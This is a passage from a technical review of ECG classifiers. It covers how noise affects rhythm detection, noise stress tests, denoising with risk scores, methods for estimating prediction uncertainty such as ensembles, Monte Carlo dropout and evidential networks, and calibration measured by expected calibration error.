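A third design predicts rhythm and quality together, using shared layers with separate outputs for each. It might report "AF, 85%" for rhythm and "class 2" for quality. This keeps the two predictions separate, but training needs both kinds of label, and an unfamiliar kind of noise can corrupt the shared features and make both outputs wrong.

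The 2017 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology (CinC) Challenge was a large test of the extra-class design. Each entry had to label recordings as normal, atrial fibrillation (AF), other rhythm or noisy. The organisers, Clifford, Liu and colleagues, gave 75 teams 8,528 recordings for training and kept another 3,658 hidden for testing (*AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, 2017). People had made the recordings at home by holding the two electrodes of a handheld device for an average of 30 seconds.

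The final score was the average F1 for the first three classes and left out the noisy class. Noise still mattered indirectly, since calling a noisy recording AF counted as a false alarm for AF. But a team gained nothing directly from a good F1 on noisy recordings, and at least one of the joint winners did poorly on them. Zabihi, Bahrami Rad and colleagues, in *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation in ECG Hand-held Devices Using a Random Forest Classifier*, report these F1 scores for their entry, which combined many decision trees and did not use a neural network:

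| Class | Cross-validation on training data | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| AF | 79.4% | 83.5% |
| Other rhythm | 75.6% | 73.4% |
| Noisy | 61.1% | 50.4% |

The labels probably caused part of the trouble. At first, only 21 test recordings (0.6%) were labelled noisy. The organisers rechecked all the recordings and raised that to 133, and a later round of expert review raised it to 252 (6.9%). The training labels hardly changed in that last round, staying at 3.3% noisy, so the teams had trained on a narrower definition of noise than the final test used.

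The experts also disagreed about which recordings were noisy. Eight of them reviewed the 1,129 test recordings on which the best entries disagreed most, with at least three experts to a recording. On the 87 labelled noisy before the review, their agreement was 0.128, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About two-thirds of the votes on those 87 were for "noisy", and most of the rest were for "normal". These were the most disputed recordings, so agreement on ordinary ones would presumably be higher.

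The three designs from the contest are hard to rank. *Detection of Atrial Fibrillation Episodes from Short Single Lead Recordings*, by Bonizzi, Driessens and Karel, describes an entry that used a gate to remove noisy recordings, then looked for AF in the rest. It scored 0.75 in the official results, while the joint winners scored 0.83 (PhysioNet, *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording*, 2017). An entry by Rubin and colleagues that combined signal-quality analysis with a convolutional network scored 0.80. The lower score of the entry with a gate is weak evidence against gates, because the entries differed in many other ways.

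There is somewhat better evidence that information about signal quality helps identify the rhythm. Clifford and colleagues combined 45 entries in a weighted vote, and adding signal quality as an input raised the score from 0.858 to 0.868. The gain is small, and the experiment didn't directly test a joint network.

### A noise stress test

Some noise will get past any check, so developers also need to test how the classifier handles it. The noise for such tests usually comes from PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, which dates from the 1980s. Physically active volunteers wore electrodes on their limbs, in positions where their own heartbeats did not show up. The three resulting half-hour recordings contain mainly baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion. PhysioNet describes electrode motion as generally the most troublesome, because it can look like ectopic beats (beats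 that start in the wrong part of the heart) and simple filters cannot easily remove it.

The test takes five steps.

1. Choose clean, labelled ECGs from patients who were not in the training data.
2. Pick a random stretch of electrode-motion noise of the same length.
3. Multiply the noise by a factor *a* and add it to the ECG. For a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, *a* = √(*P*ₑ / (*P*ₙ × 10^(SNR/10))), where *P*ₑ is the power of the ECG and *P*ₙ is the power of the noise.
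4. Run the noisy recording through the whole system, including its filters and normalisation, and compare the answer with the label of the clean original.
5. Repeat from 24 dB down to −6 dB, and plot accuracy and mean confidence at each level.

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 dB, the noise is barely visible. At 0 dB it has the same power as the ECG, and at −6 dB it has about four times as much. The invented figures below show two networks with the same accuracy.

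| SNR | Noise amplitude relative to ECG | Accuracy of both | Mean confidence, network A | Mean confidence, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 dB | 0.06 | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| 12 dB | 0.25 | 93% | 92% | 95% |
| 6 dB | 0.5 | 82% | 83% | 94% |
| 0 dB | 1 | 61% | 65% | 93% |
| −6 dB | 2 | 45% | 50% | 93% |

A confidence threshold is safe to use with Network A, since it will reject more recordings as the noise gets worse. Network B is dangerous because its accuracy falls sharply while its confidence hardly changes. The two networks would look alike on a plot of accuracy alone. Drawing the curves separately for each diagnosis also helps, because correct answers on many normal recordings can hide missed disease.

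*DeepArrhythmia* shows why the breakdown matters. Its confidence fell with noise, as it should, but at 6 dB random noise mainly harmed its results on ventricular beats and two rarer classes. Its test stopped at 6 dB, and *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025) stopped at 0 dB on the grounds that noise overwhelms the waveform below that. But confidence most needs to fall on unreadable recordings, so there is a good case for including −6 dB.

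Lim and colleagues tested their defibrillator system in twelve conditions, with two strengths of chest-compression noise and six combinations of other noise. They state the condition for every result because a rate in one condition may not predict the rate in another.

### Earlier evidence from 2021

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, used the same noise recordings to study what happens when training and test data differ in quality. They took 2,678 ECGs from the 2020 contest data, showing AF, ST depression or a normal heart, filtered out as much of the existing noise as they could, and then added noise at 5 to 10 dB. They converted one lead of each ECG into an image and classified it with a network pretrained on photographs. They tested two kinds of image, scalograms, which show how the signal's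 frequencies change over time, and attractors, which show the shape of the waves but leave out heart rate.

When a network trained on clean ECGs classified noisy ones, its F1 score fell by about 0.1 with scalograms and nearly 0.2 with attractors. Baseline wander had little effect, and performance fell most on normal ECGs. Training on noisy ECGs and testing on clean ones lowered the score by less than 0.05. Venton and colleagues therefore recommend training on noisy data when the quality of future recordings is unknown.

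This result is five years old and comes from a single lead, a narrow range of noise and a network in which only the last layer was trained on ECGs. The comparison between noise types is also rough, because the team set the strength of the three noises combined and used the same scaling for each one alone, so the separate noises did not all have the same SNR. More importantly, the study measured F1 and not confidence, so it shows that unfamiliar noise causes errors but not whether the network was confident when it made them.

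### Limits of injected noise

A major advantage of adding noise to a clean ECG is that the correct label is known even when the trace is unreadable. But the added noise is unrelated to the patient. In real recordings, movement often comes with exercise, which raises the heart rate, and a loose electrode may weaken the heart's signal as well as add noise.

The available noise recordings also lack variety. The standard database has just half an hour of each kind of noise, and PhysioNet's ready-made noisy ECGs come from only two original recordings. If developers train and test with excerpts from the same half-hour, the network may learn only that particular noise. The volunteers' equipment also differed from a modern watch or chest patch. *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings* describes a partial remedy, which is to subtract a person's typical heartbeat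 from each beat of a noisy recording and keep what is left. Developers can then collect noise from healthy people using the same device that patients will use.

The three kinds of noise also overlap. Venton and colleagues point out that it was almost impossible to record electrode motion or muscle noise without some baseline wander. The "clean" ECGs in such tests usually contain a little noise too.

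### Real noise in intensive care

Recordings from intensive care contain plenty of real noise. Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, took one ten-second segment from each of 984 patients at Kingston General Hospital in Ontario. Two critical care physicians labelled the rhythms, and a third settled disagreements. The physicians declined to label 87 segments, 85 of them because of noise. In a separate review, a physician marked 263 segments as noisy, meaning that at least a quarter of each contained fast noise or baseline wander.

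Chen and colleagues tested three networks that classified each segment as AF or sinus rhythm, the heart's normal rhythm. One was trained on ordinary diagnostic ECGs, and the other two on 84,614 Kingston segments labeled by the first network. One of these two also discarded labels that looked wrong during training. To measure uncertainty, the team ran each network repeatedly on the same segment while switching off random units (Monte Carlo dropout), hiding a random 10% of the signal, or both. They treated greater variation in the answers as higher uncertainty.

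All three networks were more uncertain about noisy segments than clean ones, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. They were also more uncertain about segments the physicians had declined to label, but only Monte Carlo dropout, alone or with the masking, distinguished these from sinus rhythm. Despite these differences, there may be no uncertainty threshold that separates the groups well.

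The predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on noisy recordings. For the two networks trained on Kingston data, the expected calibration error was 0.05 to 0.09 on all the AF and sinus segments but 0.16 to 0.20 on the noisy ones. For the network trained on diagnostic ECGs, it rose from between 0.14 and 0.16 to between 0.24 and 0.28. The uncertainty estimates did respond to noise, but a doctor could not have relied on the predicted probability of AF for a noisy segment.

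### What a strict gate discards

Rejecting every noisy recording in the Kingston data would have discarded many that physicians could read. Even if all 87 unlabelled segments were among the 263 noisy ones, the physicians could still name a rhythm in the other 176, or two-thirds of the noisy segments. Rejecting all 263 would also have removed a larger share of the AF segments than of the sinus ones, because the AF segments contained more noise.

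Sick patients' recordings are often noisy because of the illness or its treatment. People in distress may shiver, gasp for breath or need moving, and a patient in cardiac arrest may be receiving chest compressions. Some dangerous conditions can fail a quality check without any noise, since asystole is close to a flat line and ventricular fibrillation has no QRS complexes to count. A classifier tested only on recordings that pass a strict check can therefore appear to work better than it does for the patients who need it most. Developers should report how many recordings the check rejects for each diagnosis and, where possible, what those patients turned out to have. In clinical use, a rejected recording also needs follow-up, as do inconclusive results from smartwatches.

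### Cleaning the signal

Denoising can make some of these recordings usable. A network trained on pairs of clean and noisy ECGs learns to turn the noisy version back into the clean one, which can recover beats that a detector would otherwise miss. But the network can also remove a small P wave as noise, or add one where the patient has none. Lim and colleagues' reconstruction network made the second kind of error when it added organised-looking waves to asystole.

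In *TrustFlow-ECG*, Kamel and Nadeem (2026) built a denoiser that also estimates how inaccurate its output is. After it cleans a ten-second window, a second network receives the noisy trace, the cleaned trace and the difference between them, and predicts a risk score. In training, the true score combines the cleaned trace's errors in voltage, wave shape, beat positions and heart rate, measured against the original.

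They tested the system on 4,000 windows from eight MIT-BIH recordings that it had not trained on, with noise added at 0 to 20 dB. A window counted as a failure if its true risk was above the 80th percentile for the validation windows. The predicted risk identified failures with an AUROC of 0.91. Ranking the windows by their true SNR, which would be unknown in practice, gave only 0.80, so the amount of noise is an incomplete guide to whether cleaning has worked. A risk network that received only the cleaned trace scored 0.68. A bad restoration can look plausible, and software that keeps only the cleaned trace discards most of the evidence that the restoration failed.

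Rejecting the riskiest 20% of windows lowered the average heart-rate error from 6.3 to 4.9 beats a minute. Without retraining, the AUROC was 0.87 on PTB-XL recordings with the same kinds of added noise, and the heart-rate error fell from 10.5 to 9.3.

All of this noise was artificial, and Kamel and Nadeem name naturally noisy recordings as the next step. Their risk score also doesn't measure whether cleaning changes the diagnosis. If cleaning removes a P wave, the average voltage error rises very little and the heart rate error doesn't change, but a missing P wave is one of the two main signs of AF. A classifier that works on cleaned signals therefore needs its own test, and whoever reviews the result needs access to the original trace.

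## Estimating the uncertainty of a prediction

A recording can pass every quality check and still be ambiguous, or show a disease that the network never learned. Developers therefore want each prediction to come with a number that rises with the chance of an error. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, argue that ECG, EEG and similar signals could benefit from such estimates because they are noisy and because doctors need results they can interpret. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, from running one network once to training several networks and comparing their answers.

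### Methods that run the network once

The cheapest estimate is the probability the network already gives, which needs no extra training and a single pass through the network. Developers either use the confidence directly or compute the entropy of all the class probabilities, in bits:

*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ.

For a yes/no label such as AF, entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probability is 50%, and it ranks recordings by uncertainty in the same order as confidence does. With more than two classes, the rankings can differ. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 50%, 25% and 25% have an entropy of 1.5 bits, although the confidence is 50% in both cases. Both measures reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and only for recordings like those in the training data.

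A network can also learn to predict the noise in its own logits. *Uncertainty quantification with approximate variational learning for wearable photoplethysmography prediction tasks* (Bench, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, in which an extra output gives each logit a standard deviation as well as a mean. Software draws up to 100 random sets of logits from these distributions, turns each set into probabilities and averages them. The recording goes through the network only once. The training loss uses the averaged probabilities, so the network must be trained with the extra output in place.

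Suppose such a network gives AF a logit of 3, which alone corresponds to a probability of 95%. If it also predicts a standard deviation of 3, the averaged probability drops to about 80%. A large standard deviation lowers the loss on strips where the network is often wrong, such as those with heavy muscle noise, because it makes the wrong predictions less extreme. The predicted standard deviation is therefore an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

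Evidential networks also aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class instead of probabilities. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters αₖ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. The predicted probability of class *k* is αₖ/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the parameters. A common measure of uncertainty is *K*/*S*, where *K* is the number of classes.

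For a yes/no label, parameters of 2 and 2 give AF a probability of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, while parameters of 200 and 200 give the same probability with an uncertainty of 0.005. The smaller parameters represent little evidence, which is supposed to mean that the network has learned from few similar recordings. The larger ones are supposed to mean that it has learned from many, with evenly split labels. Researchers disagree about whether training produces parameters with these meanings.

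The Laplace approximation estimates the uncertainty in the weights of a network that is already trained. Training settles on one value for each weight, but nearby values may fit the data almost as well. The method measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. The steeper the rise, the more closely the data determine a weight. The method then approximates the distribution over the weights as a Gaussian whose covariance matrix is the inverse of the measured curvature.

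For a million weights, that matrix would have a trillion entries, so developers often apply the method to the last layer only. A last layer with 64 inputs and two outputs has 130 parameters, counting the offsets, and its matrix has 16,900 entries. At test time, the recording passes once through the earlier layers, and software then tries many versions of the last layer. The spread of the answers measures epistemic uncertainty about that layer only. If the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar disease into the same features as a normal heart, the method will give both recordings the same prediction and the same uncertainty.

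### Methods that compare several networks

Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Chen and colleagues used on the intensive care recordings, also switches off random units at test time. It needs only one trained network, which processes the same recording several times, and the variation between its predictions is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Researchers have used as few as four passes.

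The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026), written for PPG, warns that the variation depends heavily on the dropout rate, which is the share of units switched off. In *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026), Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues found that raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the entropy of a network's predictions on the same signals. The absolute size of the uncertainty estimate therefore means little. Bench, Desai and colleagues advise trying several rates and keeping the one that gives the best calibration on validation data.

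Variational inference replaces each weight with a distribution, usually a bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to learn. Training adjusts these curves to maximise

E[log *p*(labels | recordings, weights)] − KL(*q* ‖ prior),

where E is an average over random weights drawn from the learned distribution *q*, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far *q* has moved from a distribution chosen beforehand, the prior. The first term favours weights that fit the labels. The second keeps a weight uncertain unless the data justify narrowing it down. At test time, software draws several sets of weights and runs the network once with each, and the spread of answers is again an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

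The simplest form of variational inference treats the network's weights as independent, although a change in one can often offset a change in another. Training is also harder than for an ordinary network. Bench, Desai and colleagues tried a newer version called Improved Variational Online Newton, which estimates the spread of the weights during fairly ordinary training. They note that it works poorly with batch normalisation, a rescaling step between layers that many ECG networks use.

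A deep ensemble is simpler but usually takes the most computation. Developers train perhaps five copies of a network on the same data, each from different random starting weights, and run all five on every recording. The trained copies differ, but they tend to agree on recordings where the training data constrain the answer well. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the amount they disagree is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

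Several variants reduce the computation or memory that an ensemble needs. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different stages of a single training run, so only the computation at test time grows with the number of copies. In a batch ensemble, the members share one large table of weights in each layer, and each member rescales the table's rows and columns. A layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs has 8,192 shared weights, and each member adds only 192 of its own. A packed ensemble divides one network into several small ones that run side by side in a single pass.

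### Dividing the uncertainty of five networks

Dropout, variational inference and ensembles all give several probabilities for one recording. If *M* networks give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_M with an average of *p̄*, their uncertainty divides as follows:

total = *H*(*p̄*)

aleatoric = (1/*M*) Σₘ *H*(*p*ₘ)

epistemic = total − aleatoric.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies, and the epistemic part is the difference between the two, which comes from disagreement among the networks. This difference is never negative, because the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. Here are three invented examples for five networks and the label AF.

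| Probabilities of AF | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.43 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 (corrupted trace) | 0.97 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 0 |

When all five networks give AF a probability of 0.5, they all rate the strip as ambiguous. Muscle noise may be hiding the P waves, in which case a new recording could settle the question. When two networks give a probability near 1, two give one near 0 and the fifth gives about 0.5, the average is still 0.5, but more than half the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the networks. Repeating the recording is then less likely to help than asking a cardiologist and adding similar strips to the training data.

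The corrupted trace gets the lowest total of the three, even though it deserves the least trust. Perhaps a loose electrode produced irregular jumps that all five networks classified as irregular heartbeats. The networks learned from the same recordings, labels and preprocessing, so they can easily make the same mistake. The formula cannot distinguish a shared error from well-founded agreement. The two defibrillator networks of Lim and colleagues shared an error in this way when both advised a shock for asystole.

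### The 2021 comparison from Utrecht

In *Uncertainty estimation for deep learning-based automated analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms*, Vranken, van de Leur and colleagues (2021) made the first large comparison of these methods on ECGs. They used 526,656 recordings from two datasets at the university hospital in Utrecht and from the public CPSC 2018 database. They tested six methods of estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, alone and in combination, including dropout, variational inference, and full and snapshot ensembles. They judged the uncertainty estimates by how well they ranked predictions, how well calibrated they were, and how well they performed on out-of-distribution data.

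Variational inference with a decomposition of the sampled predictions into aleatoric and epistemic parts, and an ensemble whose networks also had the auxiliary output for noise, performed best. Modelling both kinds of uncertainty brought the largest benefit. Bench, Desai and colleagues report the Utrecht team's explanation that a network trained on so many ECGs has little epistemic uncertainty left, so modelling the larger aleatoric part helps. They also report that one of the dropout versions was overconfident on data from outside the training set.

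Without these additions, the ordinary network's confidence was roughly 30% too high or too low, according to *The 12-lead surface electrocardiogram*, an editorial in the same journal (De Jaegere, Lumens and Bruining, 2021). The network tended to be overconfident on small datasets and underconfident on large ones, which fits the mixed evidence from photographs.

Vranken and colleagues also found that cardiologists agreed less about the ECGs on which the networks were uncertain (P < 0.001). The P value makes chance a poor explanation but doesn't measure the size of the effect. Still, one would expect such a link if the networks had picked up real ambiguity. Cardiologists disagree about AF quite often. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, two cardiologists gave the same answer on 86.1% of 1,843 ECGs, but most of the ECGs were clearly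 free of AF. At least one cardiologist diagnosed AF in 270 recordings, and both did so in only 144. Agreement was lower on poor-quality recordings.

Simão, Barandas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Study of Uncertainty Quantification Using Multi-Label ECG in Deep Learning Models* that the Utrecht study allowed only one label per ECG, even though the data had several. This directly affects its uncertainty estimates. If a patient has both AF and bundle branch block, a softmax network may give each a probability of about 50%, which makes the entropy 1 bit even though neither diagnosis is in doubt. With sigmoid outputs, each diagnosis gets its own uncertainty.

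### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection*, Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues (2026) compared eleven methods on long Holter recordings cut into ten-second segments. All used the same basic 18-layer network, and most combined four ensemble members, forward passes or samples. No patient had segments in both the training and test data. The results below are for eight of the twelve models, on test patients from Long-Term AF (LTAF) and IRIDIA-AF, the two databases that also supplied the training data.

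| Method | AF segments detected, LTAF | Calibration error (ECE), LTAF | Calibration error (ECE), IRIDIA-AF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.0% | 0.230 | 0.091 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.3% | 0.089 | 0.069 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.6% | 0.095 | 0.055 |
| Variational inference | 85.1% | 0.087 | 0.082 |
| Deep ensemble | 83.4% | 0.092 | 0.054 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 91.5% | 0.061 | 0.054 |
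| Batch ensemble | 95.1% | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| Packed ensemble | 99.6% | 0.007 | 0.046 |

Rahman and colleagues recommend the batch and packed ensembles, which were the best calibrated on both databases and took little compute to run. The size of their advantage is doubtful. LTAF has 84 patients, and about a tenth of them were in the test set, so its 41,830 test segments came from only about eight people. On the larger IRIDIA-AF database, all the ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had errors between 0.046 and 0.055. When the team tested the LTAF packed ensemble on a third database, its error rose from 0.007 to 0.097.

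The single network's result is also puzzling, because Rahman and colleagues describe it as overconfident, yet it was right on about 93% of the LTAF segments. Even if it had been 100% confident every time, overconfidence could have accounted for only about 0.07 of the 0.230 error. The rest must be underconfidence, unless the team measured something other than confidence in the reported answer. Part of the other methods' apparent gain may therefore come from fixing a badly trained baseline.

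In a separate test, they varied the number of members in the batch and packed ensembles from 2 to 32. Going from two to four members helped, but beyond four, sensitivity, specificity and F1 changed by less than 0.003. They did not report how the number of members affected the quality of the uncertainty estimates, so it is unclear whether four are enough for good estimates.

*UCTECG-Net* (Asgharnezhad, Tabarisaadi and colleagues, 2026) classifies single heartbeats with a network that combines convolution with transformer layers, which use attention to relate distant parts of the signal. The network takes both the raw trace and a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequencies change over time. On 21,892 beats from MIT-BIH, an ensemble of these networks made 296 errors. It marked 110 of them (37%) as uncertain and the other 186 as certain. Monte Carlo dropout marked 23% of its own errors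 as uncertain, and an ensemble with dropout marked 40%.

Their main measure, uncertainty accuracy, makes these results look much better. It is the share of predictions that are either right and certain or wrong and uncertain, and the ensemble scored 98.51%. But marking every one of the same predictions as certain would have scored 98.65%, the ensemble's accuracy. When errors are rare, this measure hardly depends on whether the network marks them as uncertain.

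With Monte Carlo dropout, a plain convolutional network in the same study made 644 errors, about twice as many as UCTECG-Net. It flagged 439 of them as uncertain, which left 205 confident errors, compared with 237 for UCTECG-Net. However, it also flagged 1,139 correct beats, compared with 119 for UCTECG-Net. UCTECG-Net therefore produced far fewer errors and false warnings, but not fewer confident errors. Asgharnezhad and colleagues do not describe splitting the data by patient, so all of these rates may be worse for new patients.

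Neither method is clearly better on other signals either. *The Vote Hides the Failure* (2026) compared ensembles with Monte Carlo dropout for detecting murmurs in heart sounds. The ensemble had the lower average calibration error with one network (0.314 against 0.328), and dropout had the lower error with another (0.210 against 0.222). Each ranking held for every type and strength of noise tested. Calibration error differed far more between the networks than between the methods.

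In *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) tested eight uncertainty quantification techniques on AF detection and blood pressure estimation from PPG. The best technique depended on the task, the way of expressing uncertainty, the metric, and whether they measured reliability over the whole test set or over small groups. In *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification*, Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues (2024) found ensembles more robust than single networks or random sampling on ECGs. The section on other hospitals covers this comparison.

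Sološenko and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether uncertainty rises with damage to the signal. They simulated 20,000 clean 25-second PPG signals and added four types of artefact lasting 4, 8 or 12 seconds. A convolutional network detected 92% of AF in the clean signals but only 40% in those with 12 seconds of simulated sensor displacement. Detection got worse as the artefacts got longer, but the network's entropy under Monte Carlo dropout changed relatively little. A second detector used measurements of rhythm irregularity and an index of signal quality, and its entropy followed artefact length more closely. Its entropy was also lower throughout. For three of the four artefact types, its entropy on the damaged signals was lower than the convolutional network's on clean ones. An entropy threshold set for one model would therefore not work for the other.

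### Can the two kinds be separated?

Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is appealing in practice because the two call for different remedies. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* presents this separation as a standard part of both ensembles and dropout. But Bench, Desai and colleagues consider most of the common approaches not particularly effective at separating the two, and there are good reasons to agree.

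Part of the problem is that the formula limits the total uncertainty of a yes/no label to 1 bit. If noise makes all five networks output a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric part is the full 1 bit and the epistemic part must be zero, even if the patient also has a disease that none of the networks has learned. The formula therefore cannot represent a recording as both unreadable and unfamiliar.

The estimate of the aleatoric part is also least reliable when the epistemic part is large, because it averages the entropies of networks whose predictions cannot all be right. For the ensemble split between 0.95 and 0.05, the estimate was 0.43 bits. The true aleatoric uncertainty would be 0.29 bits if 95% of such strips showed AF, and 1 bit if half of them did.

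The logit-noise output has a similar weakness. A logit of 3 with a standard deviation of 3 gives a probability of about 80%, and so does a logit of 1.39 with no noise. Both give the same loss, so a single recording's label cannot determine which description is correct. The extra output may still make training more stable, which would explain why it helped in Utrecht even if it does not measure noise cleanly.

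Experiments also suggest that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are hard to separate. When Bench, Desai and colleagues changed how much randomness went into sampling the weights, the aleatoric share of the total uncertainty changed too, although the recordings were no noisier. In the intensive care study by Chen and colleagues, the uncertainty estimated by Monte Carlo dropout, which is meant to be epistemic, rose on noisy segments. The method may have failed to separate the two kinds, but the rise could also be correct, because a network trained mostly on clean traces has learned little about noisy ones.

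Sološenko and colleagues did not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. They argue that motion artefacts belong to both, since the artefacts behave like random noise but better sensors and processing can reduce them. One reply is that the boundary depends on what the developer can change. For a watch already on sale, more training data cannot recover a pulse signal lost to movement, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. An engineer designing the next watch could reduce that uncertainty with a better sensor, which makes it epistemic for them. This reply answers the objection to the definition, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

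Even a rough split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be useful in practice. Barandas and colleagues note that researchers have used it to choose which examples experts should label next, a task that only requires a sensible ranking. Developers can test the split on their own network: adding a familiar kind of noise to the test recordings should raise mainly the aleatoric part, while leaving one disease out of the training data should raise mainly the epistemic part on recordings of that disease. If both parts rise together in both tests, it is better to report only the total.

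### The dispute over evidential networks

A more serious objection to evidential networks is that their uncertainty depends on the total *S*, which the training labels don't determine. Each recording has just one label, and labels give information only about the probability αₖ/*S*. If half of a group of nearly identical strips are labelled AF, parameters of 2 and 2 fit the labels as well as parameters of 200 and 200, because both give a probability of 0.5.

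Many evidential networks use a different loss, which averages −log *p* over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For these strips, the loss is 0.83 when the Dirichlet parameters are 2 and 2, and 0.69 when they are 200 and 200. Training therefore increases the evidence without limit unless developers add a penalty, and the strength of that penalty largely determines the final amount of evidence. Because the loss and the penalty are both averages over recordings, a sufficiently flexible network would produce the same evidence from ten such strips as from ten thousand, even though the evidence is meant to reflect how much data supports a prediction.

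The best reply to the objection is that real networks are not that flexible. The weights that handle one recording also handle many others, so evidence may build up more where training data are plentiful, and the score may still rank recordings usefully. The method also takes little computation. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 network of this kind for heart attacks, whose developers argued that it was faster and lighter than earlier methods. However, the evidential networks that Grefsrud and colleagues tested on artificial data gave no reliable warning for inputs far from the training points. It seems best to test *K*/*S* on real errors, like any other score, and not to interpret it as an amount of evidence.

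### Choosing a method by computing power

| What is available | Reasonable choice | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A finished network that cannot be retrained | Its own probability, plus last-layer Laplace if the training data are available | Errors in the earlier layers go unnoticed |
| One pass, for example on a watch | An output for logit noise, or a packed ensemble | The members of a packed ensemble are small and closely related |
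| One training run and several passes | A snapshot ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout | The result depends on the training schedule or the dropout rate |
| Several training runs and several passes | Four or five separate networks, each with an output for logit noise | All the networks can share an error |

The extra passes take very little time on a server. Rahman and colleagues timed four passes at 0.13 milliseconds for each ten-second segment on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, a full day of recording, which has 8,640 segments, would take just over a second. Their operation counts are less helpful, because they list three times as many operations for the deep ensemble as for the snapshot ensemble, though both run four networks. In a hospital, the main burden of an ensemble is training and maintaining several networks, but on a battery-powered device the extra passes matter.

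Monte Carlo dropout requires a network with dropout layers. Some of the trained networks in *The Vote Hides the Failure* had none, so they would need retraining before the method could be used. Developers who might want to use it later should include dropout from the start.

Most groups cannot pretrain a foundation model on millions of ECGs five times to build an ensemble, but they can fine-tune one five times. But the resulting networks all inherit the same pretrained features, so they are likely to agree more than networks trained separately, including when they are wrong. Training two or three members from different pretrained models is probably a better use of the same computing budget. For diseases that none of those models has learned, developers also need an anomaly score, which measures how much a recording differs from the training data and does not rely on disagreement between networks.

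## Measuring and correcting calibration

An uncertainty estimate can rank recordings correctly, from most to least doubtful, even if all its values are too high or too low. That ranking is enough to choose which recordings a cardiologist should review first. But a doctor who reads "AF, 95%", or a clinic that weighs the harm of missing AF against the burden of further tests, needs about 95 in 100 such answers to be right.

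### Reliability diagrams and the ECE

A reliability diagram compares a network's confidence with its accuracy. Developers run the network on labelled recordings from patients who were not in its training data, and sort the predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7. For each bin, they plot the share of correct predictions against the mean confidence. If the network is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence.

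The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of recordings in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Here is an invented example with 1,000 ECGs.

| Recordings | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
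| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is 0.06, so the network's confidence differs from its accuracy by six percentage points on average. The diagram would also show that the network is overconfident, which the ECE alone does not.

### Errors that the average hides

Suppose another network answers 1,000 ECGs, all with a confidence of 0.95. It is right on 95% of the 950 clean ones but only half of the 50 noisy ones. Its overall accuracy is 92.75%, so its ECE is 0.0225. That looks much better than 0.06, yet its confidence on noisy recordings is too high by 0.45.

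The intensive care networks of Chen and colleagues were also much worse calibrated on noisy segments than overall. Developers should therefore report calibration separately by signal quality, diagnosis and patient characteristics such as age or sex, and give the size of each group. With 50 recordings, an accuracy of 0.50 has a margin of error of about 0.14, so a calibration gap of 0.45 is clearly real but a gap of 0.10 could be due to chance.

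### The effect of binning

The ECE also depends on the number of recordings in each bin. If a perfectly calibrated network assigns a confidence of 0.9 to all ten recordings in a bin, chance alone will make the measured accuracy differ from 0.9 by about 0.07 on average. With 1,000 recordings in the bin, the average difference is less than 0.01. Bins with few recordings therefore make the ECE too high, and *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) notes that the excess can differ between models, which makes comparisons unreliable.

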